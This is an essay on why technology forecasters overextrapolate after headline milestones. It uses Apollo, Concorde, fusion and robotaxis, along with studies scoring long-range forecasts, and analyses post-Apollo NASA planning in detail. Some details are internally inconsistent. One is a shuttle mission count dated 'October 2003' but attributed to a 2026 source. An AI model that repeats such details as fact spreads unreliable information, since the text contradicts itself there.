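# Why forecasters overextrapolate after headline technological milestones

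## What a milestone shows and what a forecast adds

Technology forecasters have often expected too much, too soon, after a celebrated first success. Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, and by the end of that year American planners were writing about a Mars landing in the 1980s, but nobody has been to Mars. Supersonic airliners, fusion power and self-driving cars all prompted similar forecasts. The successes were real in every case, but the forecasters also had to guess who would keep paying, how many customers there would be, how much engineering was left and how often the machine would work. A first success leaves these questions mostly open.

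From here on, a *milestone* means a widely reported first success that shows something can be done at least once. A *forecast target* is the later state a forecaster predicts, such as routine use, a fleet of a certain size, or a date for the next feat. Very often the target is *deployment*, meaning regular use by paying or publicly funded users rather than a demonstration.

Flying cars show that a technology can reach a milestone without being widely deployed. Mullins (2018) checked several hundred old predictions in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The paper counts "flying cars will exist by 2010" as a forecast that came true, because developers had built some by then. "Flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" did not come true, and they were still not commonplace when Mullins wrote. A working prototype proves that flying cars exist but is weak evidence that they will become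 commonplace, since they can exist for decades without a price that households would pay or a safety record that a regulator would accept.

The four main cases have turned out quite differently. In spaceflight, NASA is still working to repeat the 1969 Moon landing. It plans to test Moon landers in low Earth orbit in 2027 on the Artemis III mission (NASA, 2026) and is aiming for a crewed landing in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried its first passengers in 1976 and made its last flight in 2003, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Boom Supersonic, an American company that wants to build a successor, has only just run its prototype engine core for the first time, Aviation Week's *Boom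 Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026) reports.

| Field | Milestone | Typical forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon, July 1969 | Astronauts on Mars in the 1980s | No one has walked on the Moon since 1972 |
| Supersonic airliners | First flights of the Soviet Tu-144 (December 1968) and Concorde (March 1969) | Hundreds in airline service by 1990 | None in service |
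| Fusion power | A laser experiment in California releases more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel target, December 2022 | A commercial power plant in about ten years | No plant sells fusion electricity; the ten years are not up |
| Self-driving cars | Driverless vehicles finish a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, October 2005 | Driverless cars for ordinary people before 2020 | Paid driverless taxis operate in some cities |

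Some of these forecasts came years after the milestone beside them, but others, including well-known ones about supersonic fleets, came before it. The date a forecast was made matters as much as the date it predicts, because a forecast made before a milestone can't have been inferred from it.

### Early, never and unlucky

*Timing error* is the predicted date minus the actual date. If someone predicted that a service would open in 2017 and it opened in 2023, the timing error is minus six years, which is negative because the forecast was too early. (Mullins subtracts the other way round, so a positive number there means too early.) The threshold for a miss is partly a matter of convention. Mullins allows an error of up to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

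A forecast's timing error can be calculated only after the event has happened. For a forecast of a Mars landing in 1985, we know in 2026 only that the error will be at least 41 years if the landing ever happens. Mullins therefore calculates timing errors only for events that occurred, which leaves the worst misses out of the average. A set of forecasts can look well timed because half of them never came true. Anyone quoting an average timing error should also quote the share of targets still unreached.

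It also matters for the diagnosis whether a predicted outcome came late or never came. Robotaxis arrived later than most of their promoters predicted. The predicted fleet of several hundred supersonic airliners was never built, because airlines stopped wanting it.

*Overextrapolation* means giving a target an earlier date or a higher probability than the evidence available at the time justified. The outcome is only a clue to whether a forecaster did this, since even a reckless forecaster will sometimes be right. Sound forecasts can also fail. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of ten events should expect about three of them not to happen.

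In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 per cent, and Trump won it. The result alone doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because improbable events happen all the time, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out. Silver's own account of his method is better evidence against the estimate. By that account, he attached subjective probabilities to a pundit's hunch without building a statistical model, which was already a weakness before the vote.

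With technology the judgement is often even harder, because many famous forecasts give a date but no probability. "By 1985" might be the forecaster's best guess, a target for the engineers or a pitch to a legislature. If the forecast was "by 1985, if Congress pays for it", it isn't refuted when Congress declines. We therefore learn little about a forecaster from one miss, and more from a long run of misses in the same direction. For this reason, it helps to know the *base rate*, meaning how often forecasts or projects of the same kind have turned out as predicted, before looking at any single case.

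### The four links

Several conditions, called *links* here, must hold for a milestone to lead to the forecast target. The first is continued funding until the target is reached. The second is sufficient demand at the price. Prices can fall, and in some industries unit cost drops regularly as cumulative production grows (a *learning curve*), but that requires customers for the early, expensive units. The third is completing the remaining technical steps, which the milestone may have shortened by a lot or a little. The last is *reliability*, the share of attempts, or the amount of use, that passes without a significant failure. A taxi service needs millions of good runs, far more than the one needed for a demonstration.

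If the target requires all four, its probability is a product:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Suppose engineering is the main uncertainty for a technology, and a careful observer gives the technical link a probability of 0.3 and each of the other three links 0.7. The joint probability is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.10. If a milestone then settles the technical link completely, the 0.3 becomes 1 and the joint probability rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

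The probability has more than tripled, so ignoring the news would be a serious mistake. Yet failure is still nearly twice as likely as success. A forecaster who jumps from 0.10 to 0.8 or 0.9 has treated news about one link as news about all of them. For success to be more likely than failure after the milestone, the three other links would each need a probability of about 0.8 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51).

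Real milestones seldom settle one link completely and leave the others unchanged, and the total is sensitive to these differences. If a milestone settles only part of the engineering, raising the technical link from 0.3 to 0.6, the total is about 0.21. If it settles all of the engineering and also attracts investors and talent, raising each of the other links to 0.8, the total is 0.51 and optimism is easier to defend. A milestone can also weaken a link, because a government that was paying to win a race may stop once it has won. If the funding link drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the total is only slightly higher than before the milestone, at 0.15, even with the engineering settled.

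Each of these probabilities is for deployment by a particular date. A 0.34 chance of deployment within ten years is compatible with a much higher chance within forty, because funding can return and engineers can keep working. Overextrapolation can therefore show up as too high a probability for a given date or too early a date for a given probability, and these are often the same mistake.

### The multiple-stage objection

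Many people distrust this kind of calculation, with some reason. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how to make almost anything look improbable by listing stages on the way to it, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying. His main example is Silver's 2 per cent. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best an even chance at each, and six halves multiplied together come to a little under 2 per cent.

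By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75 per cent. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, the low forecast in August may have been defensible, since the nomination surprised a great many people, but it was harder to defend the implied claim that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

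That is the first of three faults on Yudkowsky's list, which is to use probabilities that ignore the earlier successes. The effect is easy to underrate. Suppose the three links at 0.7 share a hidden cause, such as the strength of political support. Support is equally likely to be strong, which gives each link a probability of 0.95, or weak, which gives each 0.45. Each link still averages 0.7, but the chance that all three hold is 0.47, while multiplying the averages gives 0.34. Once the first link has held, support is probably strong, so the second link's probability rises to about 0.79. If the second also holds, the third's rises to about 0.86.

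People also shy away from confident numbers. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 0.9 chance of success, so the true chance of completing all ten is about 0.35. A cautious estimator who puts every stage at 0.8 gets 0.11, and one who uses 0.7 gets 0.03. Each guess looks modest, but the product is far too pessimistic. Someone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more stages.

The remaining error is overlooking other routes to the same technology. The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology fails only if every path to it fails. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both pursued several difficult methods in parallel for this reason. In the four-link calculation, a second, independent technical route with a 0.3 chance of success would raise the technical link's probability from 0.3 to 0.51 and the overall probability from 0.10 to about 0.17.

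The identity above is true, so the dispute is over the numbers people put into it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman responds to Yudkowsky, who had cited Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious case. Kaufman replies that the probabilities in the estimate were conditional and that there seemed to be only one main route to success. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate this way how many visitors will become customers, and do better than by guessing the total. But Kaufman grants that it is really hard to imagine being in a world where the first several surprises have already happened.

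The objection is therefore strongest against long chains, numbers fixed before the milestone and never revisited, and goals that engineers can reach in many ways. Gwern accepts a chain argument if a physical law rules the goal out or if every approach must pass through the same bottleneck. The technical link has many alternative routes. A self-driving car can use various combinations of sensors, and physicists have several ways to confine a fusion fuel. Demand looks more like a bottleneck because, although a cheaper design would help, every supersonic airliner has to sell seats to much the same travellers.

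Experiments don't settle whether multiplying probabilities improves forecasts in general. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports a literature search that found hardly any evidence, for or against, on yes-or-no predictions. The nearest good evidence is about estimating quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate figures such as the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. For car accidents, the direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and the multiplied ones by a factor of less than two. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, where people were as unsure of the components as of the total, multiplying increased the typical error from a factor of about 5 to a factor of about 47.

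This evidence suggests that breaking a forecast into links should help when the links are easier to judge than the whole forecast. Funding is often easier to judge because budgets and backers tend to be public, and so is reliability when an operator publishes its failures. Demand for a product that nobody has yet been able to buy is about as hard to judge as the whole forecast, so a probability of 0.7 for that link deserves less trust than the same figure for other links.

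## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

If most long-range forecasts predict events too early, those made after milestones such as Apollo 11 need no special explanation. Several researchers have checked old forecasts, and in most of their collections fewer than half came true on time. The share ranged from 14 to 76 per cent, depending largely on which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a success. Two of the studies also found that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early.

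Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those decades with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it, and technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That makes sense, because an effect usually requires the technology to exist and many people to use it.

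### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale that ran from "bingo" through "okay" and "not yet" to "what were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 received an average rating of "okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

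The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. It rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

Whether 45 per cent is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, and they gave no probability for any single item. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they were hugely overconfident. They had written that one could find a responsible opinion supporting the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they expected about twice as many as arrived. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of a general-knowledge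 answer tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Someone can agree that an event has a "great likelihood" without being sure of it. If the phrase means a probability between 65 and 90 per cent, which Muehlhauser considers possible, Kahn and Wiener should have expected roughly 60 to 85 of the innovations to occur. They would still have been overconfident, though less grossly.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the same book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so everything on the main list should have been above 83 per cent. This assumes that the two lists' probability ranges don't overlap, and Kahn and Wiener may not have been that careful. They also denied that they were trying to predict any particular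 aspect of the future, although a list of "very likely" innovations seems to do that. They were probably overconfident on either reading, but we can't say by how much.

Albright's exercise could not have detected underestimates of technological progress. Every innovation had the same deadline, so one that arrived in 1970 scored as well as one that arrived in 1999, and the exercise did not penalize Kahn and Wiener for inventions they failed to think of.

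### Early and late errors

Mullins checked whether forecasters predict events too early or too late by looking up when the events occurred. The work was for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, mostly government or United Nations reports, and Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The team could verify 435, and excluded 12 with errors of more than 23 years from the statistics.

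Of the remaining 423 forecasts, 152 (36 per cent) came true within the permitted margin of 30 per cent of the horizon. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37 per cent, while fewer than a fifth of economic forecasts came true.

Mullins concluded that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, had reached the same conclusion. This counts against the view that forecasters generally expect too much.

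But that comparison leaves out events that never happened. Mullins's figures for the separate methods add up to 236 events that had occurred, 152 on time and 84 outside the margin. The other 187 forecasts have no date of fulfilment. Not all of these were too early, because the team also did not look for a date when a forecaster had wrongly predicted that an existing state of affairs would continue. If half of the 187 predicted something new that hadn't arrived by 2018, and the 236 split evenly between early and late, about 212 forecasts would have been too early and 118 too late.

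Very late arrivals are also missing. For an event forecast for 2000, a study finished in 2018 can measure a delay of at most 18 years.

Some of the apparent caution comes from misunderstandings. For nine of the 12 forecasts that Mullins left out, the event came much earlier than predicted, and for five of those it had already happened when the forecast appeared. In 1964, for example, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Such a weapon, the bazooka, had existed since 1942, so the forecasters presumably meant something else.

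In Mullins's sample, 187 of the failed forecasts predicted events that had not happened, and 84 predicted events that happened at a different time. A forecaster who overextrapolates from a milestone could easily make the first kind of error.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while forecasters who used quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The finding about experts doesn't hold in Mullins's later sample, where only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, the lowest share of any method. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the low share may reflect that study rather than experts in general.

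The tests don't establish Mullins's further conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess. The benchmark was a randomly chosen date within a 59-year span, which would be right 21 per cent of the time. Mullins tested whether each method was *worse* than that and, where there was no clear evidence that it was, concluded that the method was better, even for the experts, who scored 17 per cent. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, later called its benchmark unconvincing in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

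Random guessing is still a useful benchmark for comparing horizons. Because the permitted error grows with the horizon, a random guess would succeed 12 per cent of the time for a ten-year forecast and 32 per cent for a thirty-year one. Actual forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time at ten years and 37 per cent beyond twenty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did far better than chance and the longest-range ones hardly better, although Mullins concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another.

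### Why the scores differ so much

Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, report the most favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions for accuracy between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76.

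| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000, published in 1967 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts; the result is for horizons of 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts on several subjects, horizons of 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 36% |
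| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020, predicted in the 1990s | A tested, marketed or experimentally fielded system anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

Much of the difference comes from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available by 2020 if anyone in any country had built a system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or fielded it even experimentally, a standard that flying cars would meet. They did not ask whether armies had adopted the technology, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. This is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it makes the score a poor guide to the accuracy of deployment forecasts, because a system can pass without demand for it or much of a record of reliability.

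The rules also treat early arrivals differently. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success. Mullins would count a failure, because the event came 15 years early and the rule allows seven and a half. But Kott and Perconti were harsher on conditional forecasts. They turned an author's statement that something was possible if research went well into a flat prediction that it would be available.

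Scoring rules don't fully explain the differences between studies. Fye and colleagues used the same 30 per cent margin as Mullins, but the long-range forecasts they assessed succeeded less than half as often. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38 to 39 per cent for horizons of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. The choice of documents probably matters a great deal. Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and even among those the results varied widely. About one in six of the forecasts in RAND's 1964 study succeeded, compared with 19 of the 28 in NASA's report *Outlook for Space*.

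Despite their differences, three studies all found that forecasts were more accurate for computing and information technology than for other technologies. Albright's judges accepted about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication, and fewer than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots, but couldn't explain why from their data.

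Albright's explanation is that computing had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, and the trend continued. This is plausible, although "pervasive business use of computers" may also have been easy to predict. Nobody asked a panel of ordinary educated people in 1967 what they expected, so there is no way to check. If Albright is right, forecasters did well where they had a long trend to work from. A first flight is mainly evidence about engineering, but a long fall in cost is also evidence about demand and funding, because it continues only if somebody keeps buying the product.

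### Which forecasts get checked

Researchers can score a forecast only if it is clear enough to tell whether it came true. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Readers could disagree by decades about when that happened, depending on how strictly they define "reliable".

Finding out what happened is often a bigger obstacle to checking forecasts than vague wording. Mullins's team discarded only eight of its 769 forecasts as too vague, but gave up on more than 300 others for lack of time or information. In an earlier project for the US Defense Department, Mullins and colleagues extracted 2,279 technology forecasts and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The published success rates may be too high, because technologies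 that failed in the laboratory leave fewer records than those that reached the market, which makes forecasts about them harder to check.

Scoring also discards most of what forecasters said about their confidence. Mullins excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen and treated "likely" and "will" as the same, so a failed forecast counts the same whether the forecaster said "likely" and expected some misses or was certain. A success rate of 36 per cent is low, but without probabilities we can't judge how overconfident the forecasters were.

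Famous examples are a poor guide to how accurate long-range technology forecasts have been. Muehlhauser notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Skeptics often cite forecasts of Mars landings, supersonic fleets, fusion plants and driverless cars. These examples can show how forecasts go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

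One way around this is to pick forecasters who are famous for something else. Leech (*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, 2022) scored the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

A list of predictions also leaves out whatever nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti think this may be a deeper problem than any their judges had, because a country can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Forecasts that something *won't* happen would help, as in a 1981 exercise on mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. The forecasters expected nine developments to occur and nine others not to, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right. Because half the forecasts were negative, the exercise could have shown whether forecasters were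 too cautious as well as whether they were too hasty.

### What a study of milestones would need

None of these researchers sorted forecasts by whether they followed a milestone, so their averages can't show whether a celebrated success makes forecasts worse. Mullins's sample contains slight evidence that it doesn't necessarily do so. In two NASA documents written in the 1970s, after Apollo 11, 34 of 65 forecasts were right, well above the average. But the excitement of 1969 had had time to fade, and some of the forecasts from that period concerned technical details such as the data rate of relay satellites, rather than ambitious goals such as a Mars landing.

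*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests how well statistical models predict the next advance in a technological capability, using 2,393 predictions per model for the years 2005 to 2023. Four of the predictors described the history of advances at the frontier. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the models worse in most years at ranking which capabilities would advance, and the higher probabilities they assigned were too high. So extra information about a market can make forecasts overconfident even when enthusiasm plays no part. It remains unclear whether people make the same mistake after a milestone.

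A direct test would start with a list of milestones chosen without regard to what followed, so that it included technologies that took off and ones that stalled. For each milestone, researchers would gather all the dated forecasts they could find from, say, the five years before and after it. Newspapers, legislative hearings and company reports would be better sources than books of famous bad predictions.

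Forecasts made by the same people before and after a milestone would be the most useful. Suppose a group of engineers expects a new type of aircraft to enter service in 2000, then moves the date to 1990 after a successful test flight. If service begins in 1998, the original forecast was two years too late and the revised one eight years too early, so they would have done better to ignore the flight. If it begins in 1991, the original forecast was nine years too late and the revised one only one year too early, so they were right to revise.

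The researchers would also need a comparison group, because forecasters can grow bolder during an economic boom without any milestone in their field. They would have to record whether each forecast concerned a working machine or regular use, and whether it was conditional on something like government funding. They would also have to keep forecasts of things that still haven't happened, and count each as late by at least the years since its predicted date. Medical statisticians do something similar when they count a patient still alive at the end of a five-year trial as having survived at least five years.

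A wrong date wouldn't prove that a forecaster overextrapolated. Showing that requires reconstructing what a careful forecaster could have known at the time, which is hard to do cleanly with a search engine. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of the date filters in Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Later information often got past the filters, and language models that received it appeared to forecast far better than they really could.

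Scoring the outcomes may be easier to automate, because the scorer is supposed to use information from after the forecast. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports promising early results from automating parts of Leech's method, with the aim of covering many more forecasters.

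## Progress that depended on temporary funding: crewed spaceflight after Apollo 11

NASA and the White House kept their plans, budgets and memos, so historians can reconstruct unusually well what American space planners knew in 1969. They can also compare the planners' forecasts from before the Moon landing with those from just after it.

President Richard Nixon set up the Space Task Group in February 1969 to advise on what should follow Apollo. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it, and NASA's head, Thomas Paine, was a member. Eight weeks after Apollo 11 landed, the group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) concluded that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. It also described a base for 50 to 100 people in Earth orbit, a nuclear-powered rocket stage for trips to lunar orbit, and a reusable shuttle that would fly to space and back much like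 an airliner.

### Forecast, proposal or bid for money

The group mentioned several dates for a Mars mission. NASA had outlined a mission for 1981, provided that the country accepted the commitment and that NASA decided in fiscal year 1974 to develop a lander. The phrase "within 15 years" meant by 1984. But the group recommended a landing before the end of the century, as a goal rather than a commitment. It then compared programmes at different levels of spending.

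| Programme | NASA's annual spending | Crewed Mars mission |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pace | Limited by technology rather than money | Probably 1981 |
| Option I | Rising from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | About $4 billion for two years, $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | The same as Option II until the 1976 peak | Decision deferred |
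| Low level | Falling to $2–3 billion | None, and no crewed flights once the Apollo hardware ran out |

None of the three numbered options includes a mission as early as 1981. That date seems to belong to the maximum-pace programme, which the group rejected because it would cost far more than the government was likely to provide. So 1981 was the earliest date NASA thought feasible, but the group didn't recommend it. Agnew and Paine both wrote to Nixon in favour of Option II, according to *55 Years Ago*, NASA's short history of the group.

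The report was also partly a bid for money. NASA drew up the civilian options, and its head sat on the group. The group argued that the workforce built up for Apollo needed "a new focus" if the country wanted to keep it. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V Moon rocket, presented a Mars plan to the group on 4 August 1969. *Manned Mars Landing* (von Braun, Rucker and Harris, 1998) recounts that nobody gave the plan blanket approval, but that NASA later used it to argue for the shuttle as the first step towards assembling a Mars ship in orbit.

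The group had an interest in the outcome, but its engineering could still have been right. Its Mars dates depended on funding, so the missing landing doesn't refute them. But the group also made a forecast about funding, describing Options I to III as programmes at "budget levels which appear possible during the next decade". This was a weak forecast, because the group called the budgets only "possible" and gave no probability. Still, it offered the President no programme in which crewed flight continued on a shrinking budget, although NASA's budget was already shrinking.

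### The budget before the landing

The group reported that NASA's annual spending had dropped from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion in three years. The agency and its contractors had gone from 420,000 workers to about 190,000. The group assumed in all three options that spending would stop falling at once and later rise. Congress had meanwhile appropriated $3.7 billion for fiscal year 1970, less than the starting level of the options.

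Some decline in NASA's funding was to be expected as Apollo moved from building rockets and launch pads to using them. But forecasters should have worried that Congress kept refusing to pay for a successor. According to the NASA monograph *Humans to Mars*, Congress removed all the money for advanced planning and for Voyager, a robotic Mars mission, from NASA's budget in August 1967 because it saw both as the start of an expensive crewed Mars programme. In 1968 NASA stopped production of the Saturn V after 15 rockets. The most detailed design for a Mars ship, which Boeing had completed for NASA that January, needed six enlarged Saturn Vs for each expedition.

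The White House was no keener. On 11 June 1969 Nixon told the budget director that the fight against inflation would govern every agency's 1971 budget. Two weeks later Clay Whitehead, the White House aide who followed space policy, warned a senior colleague that NASA would use the enthusiasm over the upcoming Apollo 11 mission to press Nixon into a large and lasting commitment. In the memo, quoted in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a NASA history, Whitehead wanted the White House to study a NASA budget as low as $2.5 billion and suggested that NASA "be calmed down during the enthusiasm of Apollo 11".

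Outsiders couldn't read those memos, but they could follow the votes in Congress. In May 1968 the magazine *Aerospace Technology* predicted that, if the political climate was as bleak as the budget hearings suggested, there would be no more Mars lander studies for at least a year. *Humans to Mars* says there were none until the late 1980s. The politics alone therefore gave a careful observer in September 1969 good reason to think a Mars landing by 1986 was unlikely.

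The Apollo 11 landing seems to have changed the forecasts very little. Boeing's 1968 study had already scheduled the first Mars expedition for 1985–86, and a companion study by North American Rockwell, which built the Apollo command module, aimed for a landing in 1982. NASA's internal plans of June 1969 included a lunar base by 1976 and preparations for a Mars mission as early as the 1980s. Option II's date of 1986 is almost the same as Boeing's. The comparison is rough because different people made these forecasts, and Apollo's earlier successes had probably influenced them all. But it suggests that planners used Apollo 11 as an occasion to present the President with dates they already had.

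### Why the political motive weakened

Kennedy chose the Moon in 1961 largely because the Soviet Union was ahead in space and he thought other countries were judging America by its performance there. *The Space Shuttle Decision* gives three reasons why the Moon was a suitable goal. Everyone could understand it. Both countries would need new and much larger rockets, so the Soviet lead would count for little. And the United States could get there within the decade, before the public lost interest.

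Apollo's pace was a poor guide to what would follow because its funding was temporary. Kennedy picked a target that a rich country could reach in eight years, and Congress then funded a fast programme. A Mars mission in 1986 would have come 17 years after the Moon landing and needed support through four presidential elections, whereas Apollo had needed it through two. If a programme has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each election, it has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two and a 41 per cent chance of surviving four.

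The Space Task Group understood that the motive had weakened. It wrote that the race with the Soviets had been won for the short term, and that the public frustration over Soviet successes that had helped win support in 1961 for a Moon landing was gone. It still saw some hope because the Soviet Union showed no sign of withdrawing from space and could attempt something dramatic, and because the American public identified strongly with the astronauts. Neither was enough to make Congress raise NASA's budget by half or more.

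NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, so winning the race can't have started the decline. By then the Vietnam War and President Johnson's domestic programmes were competing for the money, and the Cold War had become less frightening than in 1961. The day before Apollo 11's launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a march to Cape Canaveral and told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that a fifth of the nation lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. The landing then removed the best remaining argument for spending more. Soon afterwards, Wernher von Braun remarked that too many people at NASA were waiting for another president like Kennedy to "come and offer us another planet".

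### What Nixon approved

Nixon chose none of the group's options. He thought the plans too grandiose and too expensive, and wanted NASA to compete for money like any other domestic programme. NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 because it needed the rocket to launch the Skylab space station, and budget cuts forced it to cancel two more Moon landings that September. In January 1972 Nixon approved the shuttle, but not the permanent space station it was supposed to serve or the Mars ship it was supposed to help assemble.

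The result looked more like the group's low-level programme than any of its options. No American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981. The group had explained that crewed flight is hard to cut back gradually because the factories, test sites, control rooms and skilled teams cost nearly as much for a few flights as for many. A government that wants large savings therefore has to stop flying for a while.

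The shuttle is a fairer test of the group's technical judgement than Mars, because Nixon did approve it. Options II and III assumed a decision to build the shuttle and the station in about fiscal year 1972, with both available in 1977. Nixon approved the shuttle in that fiscal year, but it first flew in 1981, so development took nine years instead of five and the timing error was minus four years. By the time of the approval, NASA had moved the expected date to 1979, which was still two years too early. President Reagan didn't approve a station until 1984, and its first part reached orbit 14 years later, as part of the International Space Station. Measured from 1977, the station's timing error is minus 21 years, of which about nine came from slower construction and the other 12 from the later decision.

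The forecasts of how the shuttle would be used were much less accurate. The group wanted it to carry people and cargo on a "routine aircraft-like basis", and NASA's economic case in the early 1970s assumed several dozen flights a year at around $10 million each. By October 2003, the shuttle had flown 113 missions (Isaacman (2026), in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). That is about five a year. The fleet never flew more than nine missions in a year, and by the time it retired in 2011, the average flight had cost over a billion dollars, roughly twenty times the forecast after adjusting for inflation. NASA also lost two of the orbiters with their crews.

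The shuttle flew less often than NASA had forecast, which explains much of why each flight cost more than forecast. Suppose a fleet costs $4 billion a year to keep ready, however often it flies. Each flight then costs $100 million at 40 flights a year, but $800 million at five. NASA's forecast of cheap flights therefore depended on frequent flights, which required a vehicle that ground crews could prepare quickly and enough payloads to fill it. People found many uses for satellites after 1969, but not enough to fill dozens of shuttle flights a year. Commercial companies later achieved frequent flights with reusable rockets.

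Funding doesn't explain everything that went wrong after Apollo. Successive governments paid for the shuttle for nearly forty years, and it still never came close to the service NASA had forecast.

### Was Mars simply too hard?

A reasonable objection is that funding hardly mattered, because NASA could not have reached Mars in the 1980s on any budget. Apollo 11 lasted eight days, while the Space Task Group expected a Mars flight to last 500 to 600 days. The group said NASA would first have to study how such a flight would affect the crew's bodies and minds, send robotic scouts, and build power, propulsion and life-support systems reliable enough to keep people alive. If the air supply fails, a crew bound for Mars may be many months from home, whereas a crew on the way to the Moon can turn back and be home within days.

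The list omits radiation, another serious problem on a long flight outside the Earth's magnetic field. NASA was still collecting basic data on it in April 2026, when the Artemis II crew carried an experiment on how human tissue responds to radiation in deep space.

Boeing's proposed Mars ship would have been 582 feet long and weighed between 1,000 and 2,000 tons when it left Earth orbit, depending on the launch date. Five propulsion modules, each with a nuclear engine, would have pushed it to Mars and back. Boeing estimated that the whole programme would cost $29 billion, about five times NASA's peak annual spending.

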